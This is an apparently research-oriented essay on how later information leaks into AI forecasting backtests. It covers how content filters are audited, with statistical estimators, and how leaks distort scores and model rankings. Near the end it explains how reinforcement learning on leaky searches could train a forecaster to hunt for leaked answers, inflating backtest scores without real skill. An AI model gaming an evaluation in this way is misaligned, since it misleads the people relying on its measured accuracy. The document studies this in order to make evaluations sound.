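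*Agentic Time Machine* gives two reasons for this mistake. The filter missed a date in the page's URL that was outside the permitted range. It also did not recognize that the snippet answered the question, because that required knowing that the weekly chart reflects the previous weekend. So even a filter that is given the answer can miss a leak if it lacks the background knowledge to connect the snippet to the answer.

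This may not have been a leak. The paper doesn't give the question's cutoff date, but if the cutoff was the day before the date in the question, as it was for the Nikkei question, the weekend's results were already public. The snippet would then be legitimate evidence that happened to settle the question, like the race report from Monaco.

### Leaks in the part of the page that nobody checks

A model can't find a leak in text it never receives. The page filter in *Agentic Time Machine* reads only the first 12,000 characters of a page. It missed none of the 41 leaks in its sample, but if the labellers also read only those characters, that count leaves out any leaks further down the page.

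To choose up to 30 passages from each long page, El Lahib and colleagues used a method called maximal marginal relevance. It picks one passage at a time, each time taking the one with the highest score:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × overlap

Here overlap is the passage's greatest similarity to any passage already chosen, and the team set λ to 0.7. The overlap penalty keeps near-copies of the same paragraph from filling all 30 places.

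A leak can easily resemble older text on the same subject. Suppose the method has already chosen a passage about when the bridge will reopen, and compares these two next:

| Passage | Relevance | Overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report that the bridge has reopened | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.255 |
| The city's repair budget | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.260 |

The method picks the budget, even though the other passage is more relevant and contains the answer. The report would probably still get one of the 30 places on a page with 35 passages, but it might not on a live blog with hundreds of similar updates.

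The harness can avoid such gaps by splitting a long page and screening every part. This takes more compute and creates more chances for false alarms, but the harness can then withhold only the part that contains the leak.

### How well models handle dates

A model deciding whether a passage is a leak may have to find a date, work out which day a phrase such as "next Tuesday" refers to, compare the date with the cutoff, and judge whether the text reports an event or anticipates it. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests part of this with CivilTime-Bench, a set of exact calculations involving clock changes, time zones, week numbers and working days. On 500 realistically worded questions, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% correctly and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 57.8%.

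These figures are a poor guide to how often a filter will err. OracleProto and BLF use newer models, and few of their decisions depend on the hour when the clocks change. Time zones matter only for events close to the cutoff, such as an election result announced late in the evening.

The same two models did much better on some older tests that *When 1+1 ≠ 2* repeated. On TimeDial, which tests everyday reasoning about time, Gemini scored 92.9% and GPT-5-nano 85.9%. On TRAM, a collection of questions about time, the form of the answer made a large difference:

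| Model | Multiple choice | Short written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 95.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 43.6% |

Choosing between "keep" and "drop" is closer to multiple choice. But TRAM's questions don't cover the harder part of a filter's job, which is judging whether an undated passage was written before a certain day.

In the paper's tests, Microsoft's Phi-4 model gave validly formatted answers 97.8% of the time when the instructions stated the required format, up from 74.6%, but its share of correct answers on the same questions fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. A harness that retries the filter's malformed replies will likewise get more validly formatted verdicts, but they won't necessarily be correct. OracleProto's verdict on the September 2025 page, for example, would have passed any format check.

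### Why developers accept more false alarms

A filter that is quicker to drop results will miss fewer leaks but lose more clean evidence. Suppose the model thinks a result has a probability *p* of being a leak. Let *L* be the harm from keeping a leak and *C* the harm from dropping a clean result. The expected harm is *pL* if the filter keeps the result and (1 − *p*)*C* if it drops it, so dropping is better when:

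*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a leak does nine times as much harm as the loss of a clean result, the filter should drop any result with more than a 10% chance of being a leak, which can mean removing one that is very probably clean.

None of the three filters prompts the model for such a probability. The developers instead influence the balance through instructions such as OracleProto's "drop when uncertain", and can't see what threshold the model applies. They could ask for a probability and set the threshold themselves after testing it on labelled examples.

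*Agentic Time Machine* argues that *L* is much larger than *C*. A forecaster that sees the answer has no reason to search further, so one missed leak can make the forecast worthless as a test. If the filter wrongly blocks a page, the forecaster can usually find the same information elsewhere with a few more searches. In the *Bugonia* case, the forecaster replaced *Variety*'s prediction with others from Awards Watch and The Hollywood Reporter.

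However, extra searches make up for random mistakes much better than for a rule that removes one kind of evidence wherever it appears.

Recovery also depends on how much the forecaster is allowed to search. The multi-agent forecaster in *Agentic Time Machine* averaged 47 rounds of tool calls per Polymarket question, so it could easily replace a missing page. OracleProto's forecasters have only four searches, so *C* is higher there, even though the filter has the stricter rule.

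### How much evidence is left

Ma and colleagues counted how many search results passed the filter in their experiment with four forecasters. The counts include repeats, and each forecaster answered the same 300 questions three times.

| Forecaster | Results returned | Results kept | Share kept | Kept per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 15,957 | 6,828 | 42.8% | 1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15,829 | 6,418 | 40.5% | 1.8 |
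| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 13,845 | 5,588 | 40.4% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 15,650 | 6,671 | 42.6% | 1.9 |

A search returned four or five results on average, and fewer than two survived. BLF's filter kept 60.5% of its results.

OracleProto's filter probably removed many clean results along with the leaks. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on about a third of the pages that passed Google's date filter. If OracleProto's search results leaked at the same rate, a perfect filter would have kept about 67% of them. OracleProto's kept about 42%, which implies it dropped at least 25 clean results out of every 100 returned, or more than a third of all the clean ones. This estimate is rough because OracleProto uses a different search provider and different questions. Ma and colleagues checked for leaks only among the results the filter kept, so they have no direct count of the clean results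 it dropped.

The share kept also doesn't measure how much useful information was lost. If a filter drops ten copies of a news report but keeps an eleventh, the forecaster may lose nothing, while dropping a single page may remove the only expert estimate. To measure the loss, an evaluator could have people identify the clean results in a sample of dropped ones, then check whether each contained anything the forecaster didn't find elsewhere.

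Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. If a stronger filter model costs too much, a second cheap model could review only the results that the filter dropped and restore those it considers clean. For BLF, it would review 897 results instead of 2,272, and Grok 4.1 Fast costs less than half as much per token as Gemini 3 Flash. Grok's existing verdicts would restore 577 of these results, but they can't show how accurate Grok is because they are also the labels. People would first need to check a sample of the 577, since any leak that Grok had mistaken for a clean result would reach the forecaster.

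## Estimating how many leaks the filter missed

An evaluator can read the dropped results to find clean ones that the filter removed by mistake. More than half of the dropped results are clean, by the BLF audit's counts. Missed leaks are much harder to find because they are rare among the kept results, which nobody has labelled. By the same counts, a person would read about 65 kept results for every leak.

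The kept pile can also be too large to read in full. OracleProto's records for one accounting period list 333,009 filter requests. If the filter kept about 42% of the results, as it did in the experiment with four forecasters, roughly 140,000 would remain. Reading them at a minute each would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Auditors therefore read a sample, use a second model to read the pile, or combine the two.

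### OracleProto's audit

Ma and colleagues combined them. They drew a random sample of 10,000 results that the filter had kept from their main benchmark and used OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol to look for leaks. People then checked every result the model flagged and a random 1,000 of the rest.

| GPT 6.1 Sol's verdict | Results | Checked by people | Confirmed leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 137 | 137 | 137 |
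| Clean | 9,863 | 1,000 | 0 |

The team reports a residual leakage rate of 137 in 10,000, or 1.37%, under its looser criterion, which permits schedules and predictions.

The other 8,863 results could still contain leaks even if a sample of 1,000 has none. If a share *u* of the passed results were leaks, a random 1,000 would contain none with probability (1 − *u*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when *u* is about 0.3%, which is the usual 95% upper bound. For zero findings in *n* items, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. The model could have missed as many as about 30 leaks among the 9,863 passed results, which would bring the total to 167 and the rate to about 1.7%.

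The count of 137 also depends on which 10,000 were sampled. Another sample of that size could easily have given a rate anywhere from 1.15% to 1.6%. If both uncertainties made the estimate too low, the true rate would be about 1.9%.

Even these bounds are somewhat optimistic because they treat the results as independent. The benchmark included 24,300 forecasts on only 300 questions, so the same page could appear in the sample several times, and an auditor learns little more from ten copies of a page than from one.

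Ma and colleagues also do not say whether the reviewers knew the model's verdicts. Complete agreement is plausible for obviously clean results but more surprising for 137 flags, since some would normally be borderline. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, consider it essential to hide such verdicts from reviewers, because seeing them influences even well-motivated ones.

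### Why a low rate does not prove high recall

The 1.37% describes the kept pile. Recall also depends on how many leaks the filter dropped, and Ma and colleagues did not audit the dropped pile. Suppose that a search returns 100 results, the filter keeps 42, and 1.37% of those are leaks. About 0.58 leaks then remain, but recall could be almost anything:

| Leaks among the 100 results | Leaks kept | Recall |
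|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.58 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 81% |
| 1.37 | 0.58 | 58% |

The last row describes a filter that drops 58 results at random. OracleProto's filter almost certainly does better, since date-filtered searches usually return far more leaks, but the audit can't show how much better.

Lawyers have argued over the same problem for years. Before a trial, software and human reviewers search millions of documents for the relevant ones, and the two sides may dispute how many they missed. One common check is to sample the discarded documents. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, give the formula for the resulting measure, called elusion:

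elusion = missed relevant documents / all discarded documents

Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. For a leak filter, the relevant documents are leaks and the discarded ones are the results the filter keeps, so elusion is the residual leakage rate. Grossman and Cormack show that low elusion does not by itself mean a review worked well. In a collection where 1% of the documents are relevant, a review that finds none of them has an elusion of just 1%.

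*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, gives a fuller example. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave four million unread. From a sample of the unread pile, they estimate that it contains 80,000 relevant documents, so recall appears to be 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. But samples from the other two piles show that 25,000 of the documents marked relevant were irrelevant and 300,000 of those marked irrelevant were relevant. Recall is actually 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

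The example is invented, and its author works for a company that advises on such reviews. But the article also describes a comparison that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. The estimated recall was 100% based on a sample of the documents the software had discarded, but 64% based on a blind review of documents from the whole collection.

An evaluator who treats every result the filter drops as a leak makes the same mistake. For BLF, this would give a recall of 897 / (897 + 21), or 97.7%, instead of the 93.8% the audit found by checking both dropped and kept results.

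### The same filter with a different search engine

The residual leakage rate also depends on how many leaks the search engine returns. Let π be the share of leaks before filtering, *m* the share of leaks that the filter misses, and *d* the share of clean results that it drops. By Bayes' rule:

residual leakage rate = *m*π / (*m*π + (1 − *d*)(1 − π))

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* uses an equivalent formula to calculate the probability that someone who tests negative is healthy. That probability also depends on how common the disease is.

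BLF's filter missed 6.2% of the leaks and dropped 29.9% of the clean results. As an illustration, suppose that these two rates stayed the same in a pool with more leaks:

| Leaks before filtering | Residual leakage rate |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.0093 / (0.0093 + 0.5959) = 1.5% |
| 33% | 0.0205 / (0.0205 + 0.4697) = 4.2% |

The first row matches BLF's audit. The second uses roughly the share of pages that El Lahib and colleagues found to contain later information despite Google's date filter. In practice, the filter's error rates would change too, because that share includes trivial leaks, such as new copyright dates, and full pages are harder to screen than search extracts. But even if the error rates stayed the same, switching search engines could nearly triple the rate of leaks left after filtering.

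The formula gives a lower residual leakage rate when a filter drops fewer clean results, even if the forecaster sees the same leaks. If BLF's filter had dropped no clean results, its rate would have been 1.1% instead of 1.5%, because the leaks it missed would have made up a smaller share of the results it let through. A low residual rate can therefore mean either that the filter catches more leaks or that it keeps more clean results.

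The similar figures for OracleProto (1.37%) and BLF (1.5%) don't show that the two filters are equally good, because the systems used different search providers, questions and definitions of a leak.

### From results to questions

A forecaster reads many results for each question, and one leak can give away the answer. On questions where it searched the web, BLF's agent received an average of about 18 results that passed the filter. If each had an independent 1.5% chance of being a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or 24%. With 100 results per question, it would be 78%.

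The audit found 21 missed leaks, which affected 14 of the 76 questions (18.4%). If the leaks had fallen at random on questions with equal numbers of results, they would have affected about 18 questions, and would have affected 14 or fewer less than 2% of the time. The leaks may have clustered because a page that someone keeps updating can turn up in several searches for the same question, and because some subjects attract more updated pages than others. Some questions probably also had more results than others, which would concentrate the leaks too.

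*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also gives a figure of 7.0%, which is a share of all 200 questions, while 18.4% is a share of the 76 for which the agent searched the web. Both are correct, but 18.4% is more informative about the filter, which had nothing to screen on the other 124. According to the paper, neither figure measures how much the leaks changed the forecasts.

An evaluator can start with the largest acceptable share of exposed questions and calculate the residual leakage rate that would meet it. With 18 independent results per question, keeping that share below 5% would require a residual leakage rate below about 0.28%. To show this with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to check more than 1,000 kept results and find no leaks.

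### When the auditor misses the same leaks

Using a second model as the auditor saves human labour, but it may miss the same leaks as the filter. Suppose 100 leaks reach the filter, 90 with a clear date and ten without, and the filter and the auditor each detect all the dated leaks but only one of the undated ones. The filter then misses nine leaks, and the auditor finds at most one of them.

The filter drops 91 leaks and keeps nine, all undated, so its recall is 91%. The auditor will probably find only one of those nine, which would make the filter's recall appear to be 91 / 92, or 99%. The auditor finds 91% of leaks in ordinary search results, but that rate doesn't apply here because the filter has already removed the easy cases.

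OracleProto's audit, like BLF's, used another company's model to make shared mistakes less likely. It checked a Qwen filter with an OpenAI model. But changing the model may not help catch undated leaks, which human reviewers may miss too. Giving the auditor more information, such as the question, its answer or the rest of the page, would help more.

Evaluators could also test the auditor by adding leaks, such as "Drivers got their bridge back in time for midsummer", to clean articles and counting how many it finds. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments that used a similar method on software requirements documents, which describe what a program must do. Researchers put 15 to 29 known defects into each of four documents before professionals inspected them. The result for the auditor would be useful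 only if the planted leaks were as subtle as the real ones.

### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an unreliable test. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive in two steps. For a leak audit, let *f* be the share of kept results that the auditor flags and ρ the true share of leaks. Let α be the auditor's recall and β its specificity, the share of clean results that it correctly passes. The flags consist of real leaks and false alarms:

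*f* = αρ + (1 − β)(1 − ρ)

Solving for ρ gives:

ρ = (*f* + β − 1) / (α + β − 1)

In BLF's audit, Grok flagged 21 of 1,375 kept results, so *f* is 1.53%. Nobody has measured Grok's error rates on this task. If its recall were 80%, the corrected rate would depend heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9% |
| 99.5% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 0.7% |
| 98% | −0.6% |

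A negative rate is impossible. If Grok's specificity were 98%, it would have flagged about 2% of the results even if none were leaks. The audit's rate was 1.53%, so a specificity of 98% doesn't fit unless sampling error explains the difference.

Edwards and colleagues' example shows how uncertain the correction can be. Of 225 pregnant women and girls tested for HIV in East Africa, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could have been anywhere from close to zero to nearly 10%. The estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

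When leaks are rare, it is better to have people check every flag, as Ma and colleagues did. This removes the false alarms, so the auditor's specificity no longer matters. For BLF, they would have to read 21 results.

The estimate still needs to be corrected for leaks the auditor misses, using the auditor's recall on results like those the filter kept. Otherwise the estimate may be too low, as *AIA Forecaster*'s 1.65% probably is.

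### Comparing two auditors

Another method, capture-recapture, does not require knowing the auditor's recall. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of a population when they cannot catch every animal. They mark the animals from one catch, release them, and count how many turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, they have probably seen most of the population.

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applied this method to official and church death records. If *a* deaths are in both sets, *b* only in the official records and *c* only in the church records, the estimated number missing from both is *bc*/*a*.

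To estimate the number of leaks the filter missed, two auditors would read the same set of results that it let through. If both find the same 80 leaks, the first finds 40 more that the second misses, and the second finds 20 more that the first misses, then they have probably both missed another 40 × 20 / 80 = 10, for a total of 150.

The formula assumes that an auditor is equally likely to find a leak whether or not the other auditor found it. If both tend to find the same leaks, the estimate is too low, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains for disease records. Suppose the kept pile has 100 easy leaks and 100 hard ones, and each auditor finds 90% of the easy leaks and 10% of the hard ones. Each auditor then finds 100 leaks, and they have about 82 in common. The formula estimates 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122 leaks, when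 the true number is 200. Using models from different companies wouldn't solve this, because the same leaks could be hard for both.

False alarms instead make the estimate too high. Takamatsu and colleagues tested this on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where the compiled code records each time one part of the proof uses another. They compared these records with the uses that a simple text search found. Only 81.8% of the search's matches were correct, and capture-recapture estimated 1.22 times the true number of uses. When one list is complete and correct, the basic formula gives the true number divided by the other list's precision, and 1 / 0.818 is 1.22. When there are both shared blind spots and false alarms, an evaluator can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

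A better design is to replace one auditor with people who label a random sample. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this design to count breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta. It combines error-prone reports from an existing system with a careful review of 200 patients' records. Because those patients were chosen at random, the sample was independent of the reports.

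OracleProto's audit used nearly the same method. Reviewers confirmed that all 137 results the model flagged were leaks, then read about a tenth of the results it passed, so each leak found there would have counted as about ten. They found none, so the estimated total is 137. One missed leak in that sample would have raised the estimated leak rate from 1.37% to 1.47%.

### What an audit report should state

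The two piles need samples of different sizes. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a 2023 guide for lawyers, recommends a default of checking 400 of the documents selected by a keyword search but 6,000 of those excluded, where relevant documents are much rarer. For a content filter, the larger sample should come from the kept pile. If the evaluator changes the filter after seeing the results, the next audit needs a new sample. Otherwise, the evaluator could keep adjusting the filter until the original sample looked clean.

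A report on the audit should then state:

- the definition of a leak, and any difference from the filter's own rule
- the search engine, the filter model and the auditor, with versions and dates
- the size of the kept and dropped piles, how the team sampled each one, and whether repeated pages count more than once
- the number of flags and confirmed leaks in each sample, with confidence intervals
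- who checked the labels, and whether they knew the earlier verdicts
- the share of leaks before filtering, the recall and the residual leakage rate
- the number of questions with at least one missed leak, and the number of questions in the audit

The two audits cover different parts of this list:

| | OracleProto | BLF |
|---|---|---|
| Kept results audited | 10,000 | 1,375 |
| Dropped results audited | None | 897 |
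| Labels checked by people | 1,137 | None |
| Leaks before filtering | Unknown | 15.0% |
| Recall | Unknown | 93.8% |
| Residual leakage rate | 1.37% | 1.5% |
| Questions with a missed leak | Not reported | 14 of 76 |

The gaps could be filled quickly. Ma and colleagues could estimate recall by having people label 400 dropped results. For BLF, someone could read the 21 flagged results and a random sample of 400 kept results that Grok passed. If that sample contained no leaks, we could be 95% confident that at most about 0.75% of the results Grok passed were leaks.

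## How much leaks and filtering change measured accuracy

To measure how much leaks change a forecaster's score, an evaluator has to run the same model on the same questions with and without the later information. The leak rate alone is not enough, because some leaks are trivial and the forecaster may overlook or disbelieve the others. Three teams have made this measurement, each with a different comparison.

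### Forecasts from clean pages and leaking pages

After their audit, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b some of the pages they had graded and asked it to forecast 93 yes-or-no questions, each under five conditions. They chose questions that opened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. For each one, Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer.

| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
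|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Clean pages (grade 0) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak hints to full answers (grades 2–4) | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Strong leaks (grades 3–4) | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Direct answers only (grade 4) | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Strong leaks more than halved the mean score, from 0.242 to 0.108. The median score corresponds to a probability of about 68% for the correct outcome with clean pages and 88% with strong leaks.

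A forecaster that trusted the leaked answers would have scored close to zero. The team's instructions probably kept the model from trusting them. The team told it that the question's criteria "have not yet been satisfied", that the search results might have ambiguous dates, and that good forecasters favour the status quo. A model that followed these instructions had reason to doubt a page reporting the outcome, so leaks might help more in a system with different instructions.

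Surprisingly, the model did worse with direct answers alone than with a mixture of direct answers and strong hints. El Lahib and colleagues attribute this to corroboration, arguing that the additional pages help the model interpret the evidence and keep it from overreacting to one misleading or misread passage. The equal medians fit this explanation, because they mean the typical forecast was just as good and the difference came from a few bad misses. But a difference of 0.021 across 93 questions totals about two points of squared error, which two confident wrong answers could produce. The team gives no confidence intervals, so the difference may be due to chance.

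Some of the "direct answers" may also have been grading errors. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, and its grades of 4 did not always match the human grades. With only 2.6 such pages per question, one misgraded page could have supplied most of the forecaster's evidence.

The 73.5 clean pages did not help either, but this test may understate the value of leak-free search. The cutoff was the day each question opened, often long before the outcome, when there may have been little to find. The selection removed any page with relevant later information, including many regularly updated reference pages. The model also received a fixed set of pages and could not search for missing information.

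The drop to 0.108 applies only to questions whose search results contained an answer, because the team chose the 93 questions on that basis. In the full audit, 41% of questions searched on Google met this condition. The forecaster also received only the leaking pages, whereas a real search would mix them with dozens of clean ones. The experiment is best read as an estimate of how much leaks help once a forecaster has read them.

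### A date filter with and without a content filter

Ma and colleagues compared whole search systems. Four models answered the same 300 questions three times under each of three conditions: no search, search with a date filter, and search with both a date filter and OracleProto's content filter. Scores run from 0 to 100, with more weight for harder types of question and partial credit for questions with several correct answers. Random guessing would score about 34.

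To keep changes to the web from affecting the comparison between conditions, the team saved the results of earlier searches for each model, question and attempt. A model that repeats a saved query gets that query's saved results. For a new query, it gets the five saved results whose wording overlaps most with the query. When the content filter drops a result, nothing replaces it.

| Model | No search | Both filters | Date filter only | Gain from filtered search | Loss from content filter |
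|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.45 | 56.10 | 72.45 | 10.65 | 16.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.45 | 58.09 | 73.21 | 16.64 | 15.12 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.23 | 60.79 | 73.44 | 18.56 | 12.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.07 | 58.93 | 72.03 | 17.85 | 13.10 |

The content filter lowered every model's accuracy by 12.65 to 16.35 points, and none of the 95% confidence intervals comes near zero. The filter removed 40–60% of the apparent benefit of search. The remaining benefit was still 10.65 to 18.56 points, so these models, unlike gpt-oss-120b in the previous experiment, gained from screened results. Their search cutoff was only a day before resolution, when much more evidence was legitimately available.

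For comparison, only 11.0 points separated the best and worst of the 27 configurations in the main benchmark, where every result went through the content filter. Qwen 3.5 Flash, one of the cheapest models, scored 72.03 with the date filter alone, while the benchmark's leader, GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, scored 68.7 with both filters. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the search setups differed, but a reader who saw them without a note on filtering could easily conclude, wrongly, that Qwen 3.5 Flash is the stronger model.

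#### Why the loss is not all leakage

Ma and colleagues caution that the loss reflects more than inflation from leaks, because their strict filter also removes evidence that would have helped an honest forecaster. The loss therefore overstates how much leaks inflated accuracy.

Other parts of the design have the opposite effect. The filter misses some leaks, which still raise the filtered scores. The saved results also came from searches by models that had seen only filtered evidence. In an ordinary leaky backtest, a model that spotted a hint of the outcome could run a new search to confirm it, but in the date-only condition it could not.

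Filtering can also inflate a forecaster's measured accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article with a later update may also contain older evidence against the eventual outcome. Suppose the newspaper had added news of the bridge's reopening to its report on the engineers' pessimistic estimate. The filter would drop the whole article, and without the estimate the forecaster would predict a June reopening more confidently and score better than it should.

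To help separate these effects, the harness could add a fourth condition that uses the looser rule from Ma and colleagues' audit, which allows schedules and predictions. The difference between that score and the fully filtered one would show how much accuracy the stricter rule loses by removing legitimate evidence.

### Filtered search against the open web

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* reports the largest drop of the three. Five models answered 61 resolved questions from the FutureX archive, first with unrestricted access to the web and then with the Time Machine's filters. Each score is the average of three runs, on a 100-point scale in which the hardest level counts for 40%.

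| Model | Open web | Filtered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.11 | 35.02 | 34.09 |
| GLM-5 | 67.45 | 30.94 | 36.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.39 | 33.13 | 31.26 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.64 | 27.13 | 33.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.81 | 22.80 | 25.01 |

Scores fell by 10 to 28 points on questions with a few options, where a model can often guess correctly, but by 30 to 50 points on the hardest level, which asks mostly for exact figures. With access to the open web, GPT-5.4 gave Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026 to the exact cent in all three runs.

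None of the models scored close to 100 on the open web. The paper gives three reasons for the failures: some pages had disappeared or moved behind paywalls, some searches missed pages that still existed, and some models misread or discounted a page that had the answer.

An unrestricted web search is a weaker comparison than a date-filtered one because hardly anyone would run a backtest without a date filter. The drop of 25 to 37 points includes the effect of all the leaks that an ordinary date filter would have stopped, so it does not measure what the content filter adds. It also includes the effect of losing correct predictions that the Time Machine removes because it has access to the answer.

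Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, give some idea of how much date limits alone change accuracy. They had Kimi K2.5 research resolved questions from Manifold, a prediction site. They set a date limit in the search engine and discarded pages that had no usable publication date or one after the cutoff. With these limits, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 75.9%, or from 84.6% to 74.3% when the model also had instructions about the cutoff. Claude Opus 4.8 checked 200 of the date-limited runs and still found later information in 23. The questions and scoring differ from those in *Agentic Time Machine*, so one drop cannot be subtracted from the other.

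#### Whether filtered scores predict live ones

*Agentic Time Machine* also compares its filtered scores with results on live FutureX questions from one week in May 2026. The correlation was 0.92 across 11 runs, which is encouraging.

However, the 11 runs come from only five methods, and repeated runs of a method share the same live score. A correlation of 0.92 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.98 with 11 independent runs, but 0.20 to 0.99 with five. Four of the five methods also use GPT-5.4, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well the filter ranks different models.

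The paper does not test whether open-web scores would also have tracked the live results. They might have, at least in part, since GPT-5.4 beat Kimi K2.5 with and without the filter. A correlation also depends only on the order and spacing of the scores, so it would be just as high if the filter lowered every score by ten points too many.

### Why one study found almost no effect

These large effects seem to contradict *AIA Forecaster*, where removing or neutralising flagged forecasts changed the Brier score by less than 0.001. Much of the disagreement disappears once the share of affected questions enters the calculation. Let *s* be the share of questions on which the forecaster read and used a leak. Let *U* be its mean Brier score on the unaffected questions, and let *L* and *C* be its mean scores on the affected ones with the leaks and without them:

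measured score = (1 − *s*)*U* + *sL*

honest score = (1 − *s*)*U* + *sC*

inflation = *s*(*C* − *L*)

El Lahib and colleagues' experiment supplies rough values for *C* (0.242) and *L* (0.108). If the unaffected questions are equally hard, so that *U* is also 0.242, the average changes as follows:

| Share of questions affected | Measured score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.242 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.241 | 0.001 |
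| 5% | 0.235 | 0.007 |
| 20% | 0.215 | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.175 | 0.067 |

The same leak can therefore greatly change the forecast for one question but hardly affect the average. El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which *s* could be close to 100%, while the AIA Forecaster's test covered a whole benchmark.

That test could not detect the effect of missed leaks, but another result in the report limits how large it could be. On ForecastBench, the system scored 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 with its best search method. Leaks therefore contributed at most 0.0090, the full benefit of search, unless the leak-free results made the forecasts worse. This limit is looser than the one implied by the robustness test, but it does not depend on the judge.

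A large benefit from search does not by itself indicate leaks. The AIA Forecaster's score on the 64 live prediction markets worsened from 0.1002 to 0.3609 without search. An evaluator who sees a big improvement from search in a backtest needs to know how much of it would also appear on live questions.

The formula also gives a worst case when an evaluator knows how many questions were exposed but not how much the leaks helped. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses this reasoning for models that try to predict market prices from written summaries. Four of the 512 summaries in one test contained the price or a figure close to it. Scores on each question could range from −5 to 0, so those four summaries could change the average gap between two models by at most 5 × 4/512, or about 0.039. Leaks alone cannot explain a larger lead.

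### How leaks can change the ranking

Leaks preserve the ranking of forecasters only if *s*(*C* − *L*) is about the same for all of them. Suppose one system would have a Brier score of 0.200 without leaks and uses leaks on 5% of the questions. Another would score 0.210 without leaks, but it searches more and uses leaks on 25%. If each leak lowers the Brier score on its question by 0.134, the measured scores are 0.193 and 0.177, so the weaker forecaster ranks first.

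Models also differ in how much they gain from the same extra information. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) showed this using market prices, which are legitimate evidence if they date from before the cutoff. Seeing the price improved the Brier scores of four leading commercial models by 0.055 to 0.075, but improved the score of the team's own smaller model by only about 0.04. The smaller model led Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.002 when neither saw the price, but that lead would have disappeared if both had seen it.

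The direct evidence that filtering changes how models rank is only suggestive. In *Agentic Time Machine*, GLM-5 beat GPT-5.4 by three points on the open web and lost by two with the filter on. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, Qwen 3.5 Flash came second of four with both filters and last with the date filter alone. All these gaps are small relative to the variation between runs or questions. The apparent win of gpt-oss-120b over Claude Sonnet 4 and the market is a clearer warning. *AIA Forecaster* dismissed that result as a mirage after finding leaks in many of the model's searches.

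Leaks can also change the gaps between models' scores. Ma and colleagues' four models were within 1.4 points of each other with the date filter alone, but 4.7 points apart with both filters. Easy access to answers seems to have hidden differences in forecasting ability. In *Agentic Time Machine*, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 13 points behind the next model on the open web, but only four points behind with the filter on. The leaks probably widened that gap because the models differed in how well they found and trusted the leaked answers.

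### Training forecasters on leaky searches

Leaks may do more lasting damage when developers use past questions to train a forecaster. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the behaviour in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Afifi and colleagues use eight attempts per question and a reward of one minus the Brier score.

Suppose a model attempts the bridge question eight times. In seven attempts it forecasts 30% and scores 0.51 each time. In the eighth it finds the July caption, forecasts 98% and scores 0.9996. The average score is 0.57, so training reinforces whatever the model did in the eighth attempt, such as searching for "bridge reopen" and trusting the first report of an outcome. Over many questions, the model could become better at finding leaks, which would raise its backtest score but not help on live questions.

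Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same forecaster trained by reinforcement learning on leaky searches and on filtered ones. In the closest experiment, Cai and colleagues trained small models to imitate Kimi K2.5, using about 11,000 to 12,000 examples of it researching past questions, mixed with general search tasks. One group learned from unrestricted searches and the other from date-limited ones. They tested both groups on 246 ForecastBench questions that resolved in May 2026.

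| Small model | Trained on unrestricted searches | Trained on date-limited searches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.317 | 0.255 |
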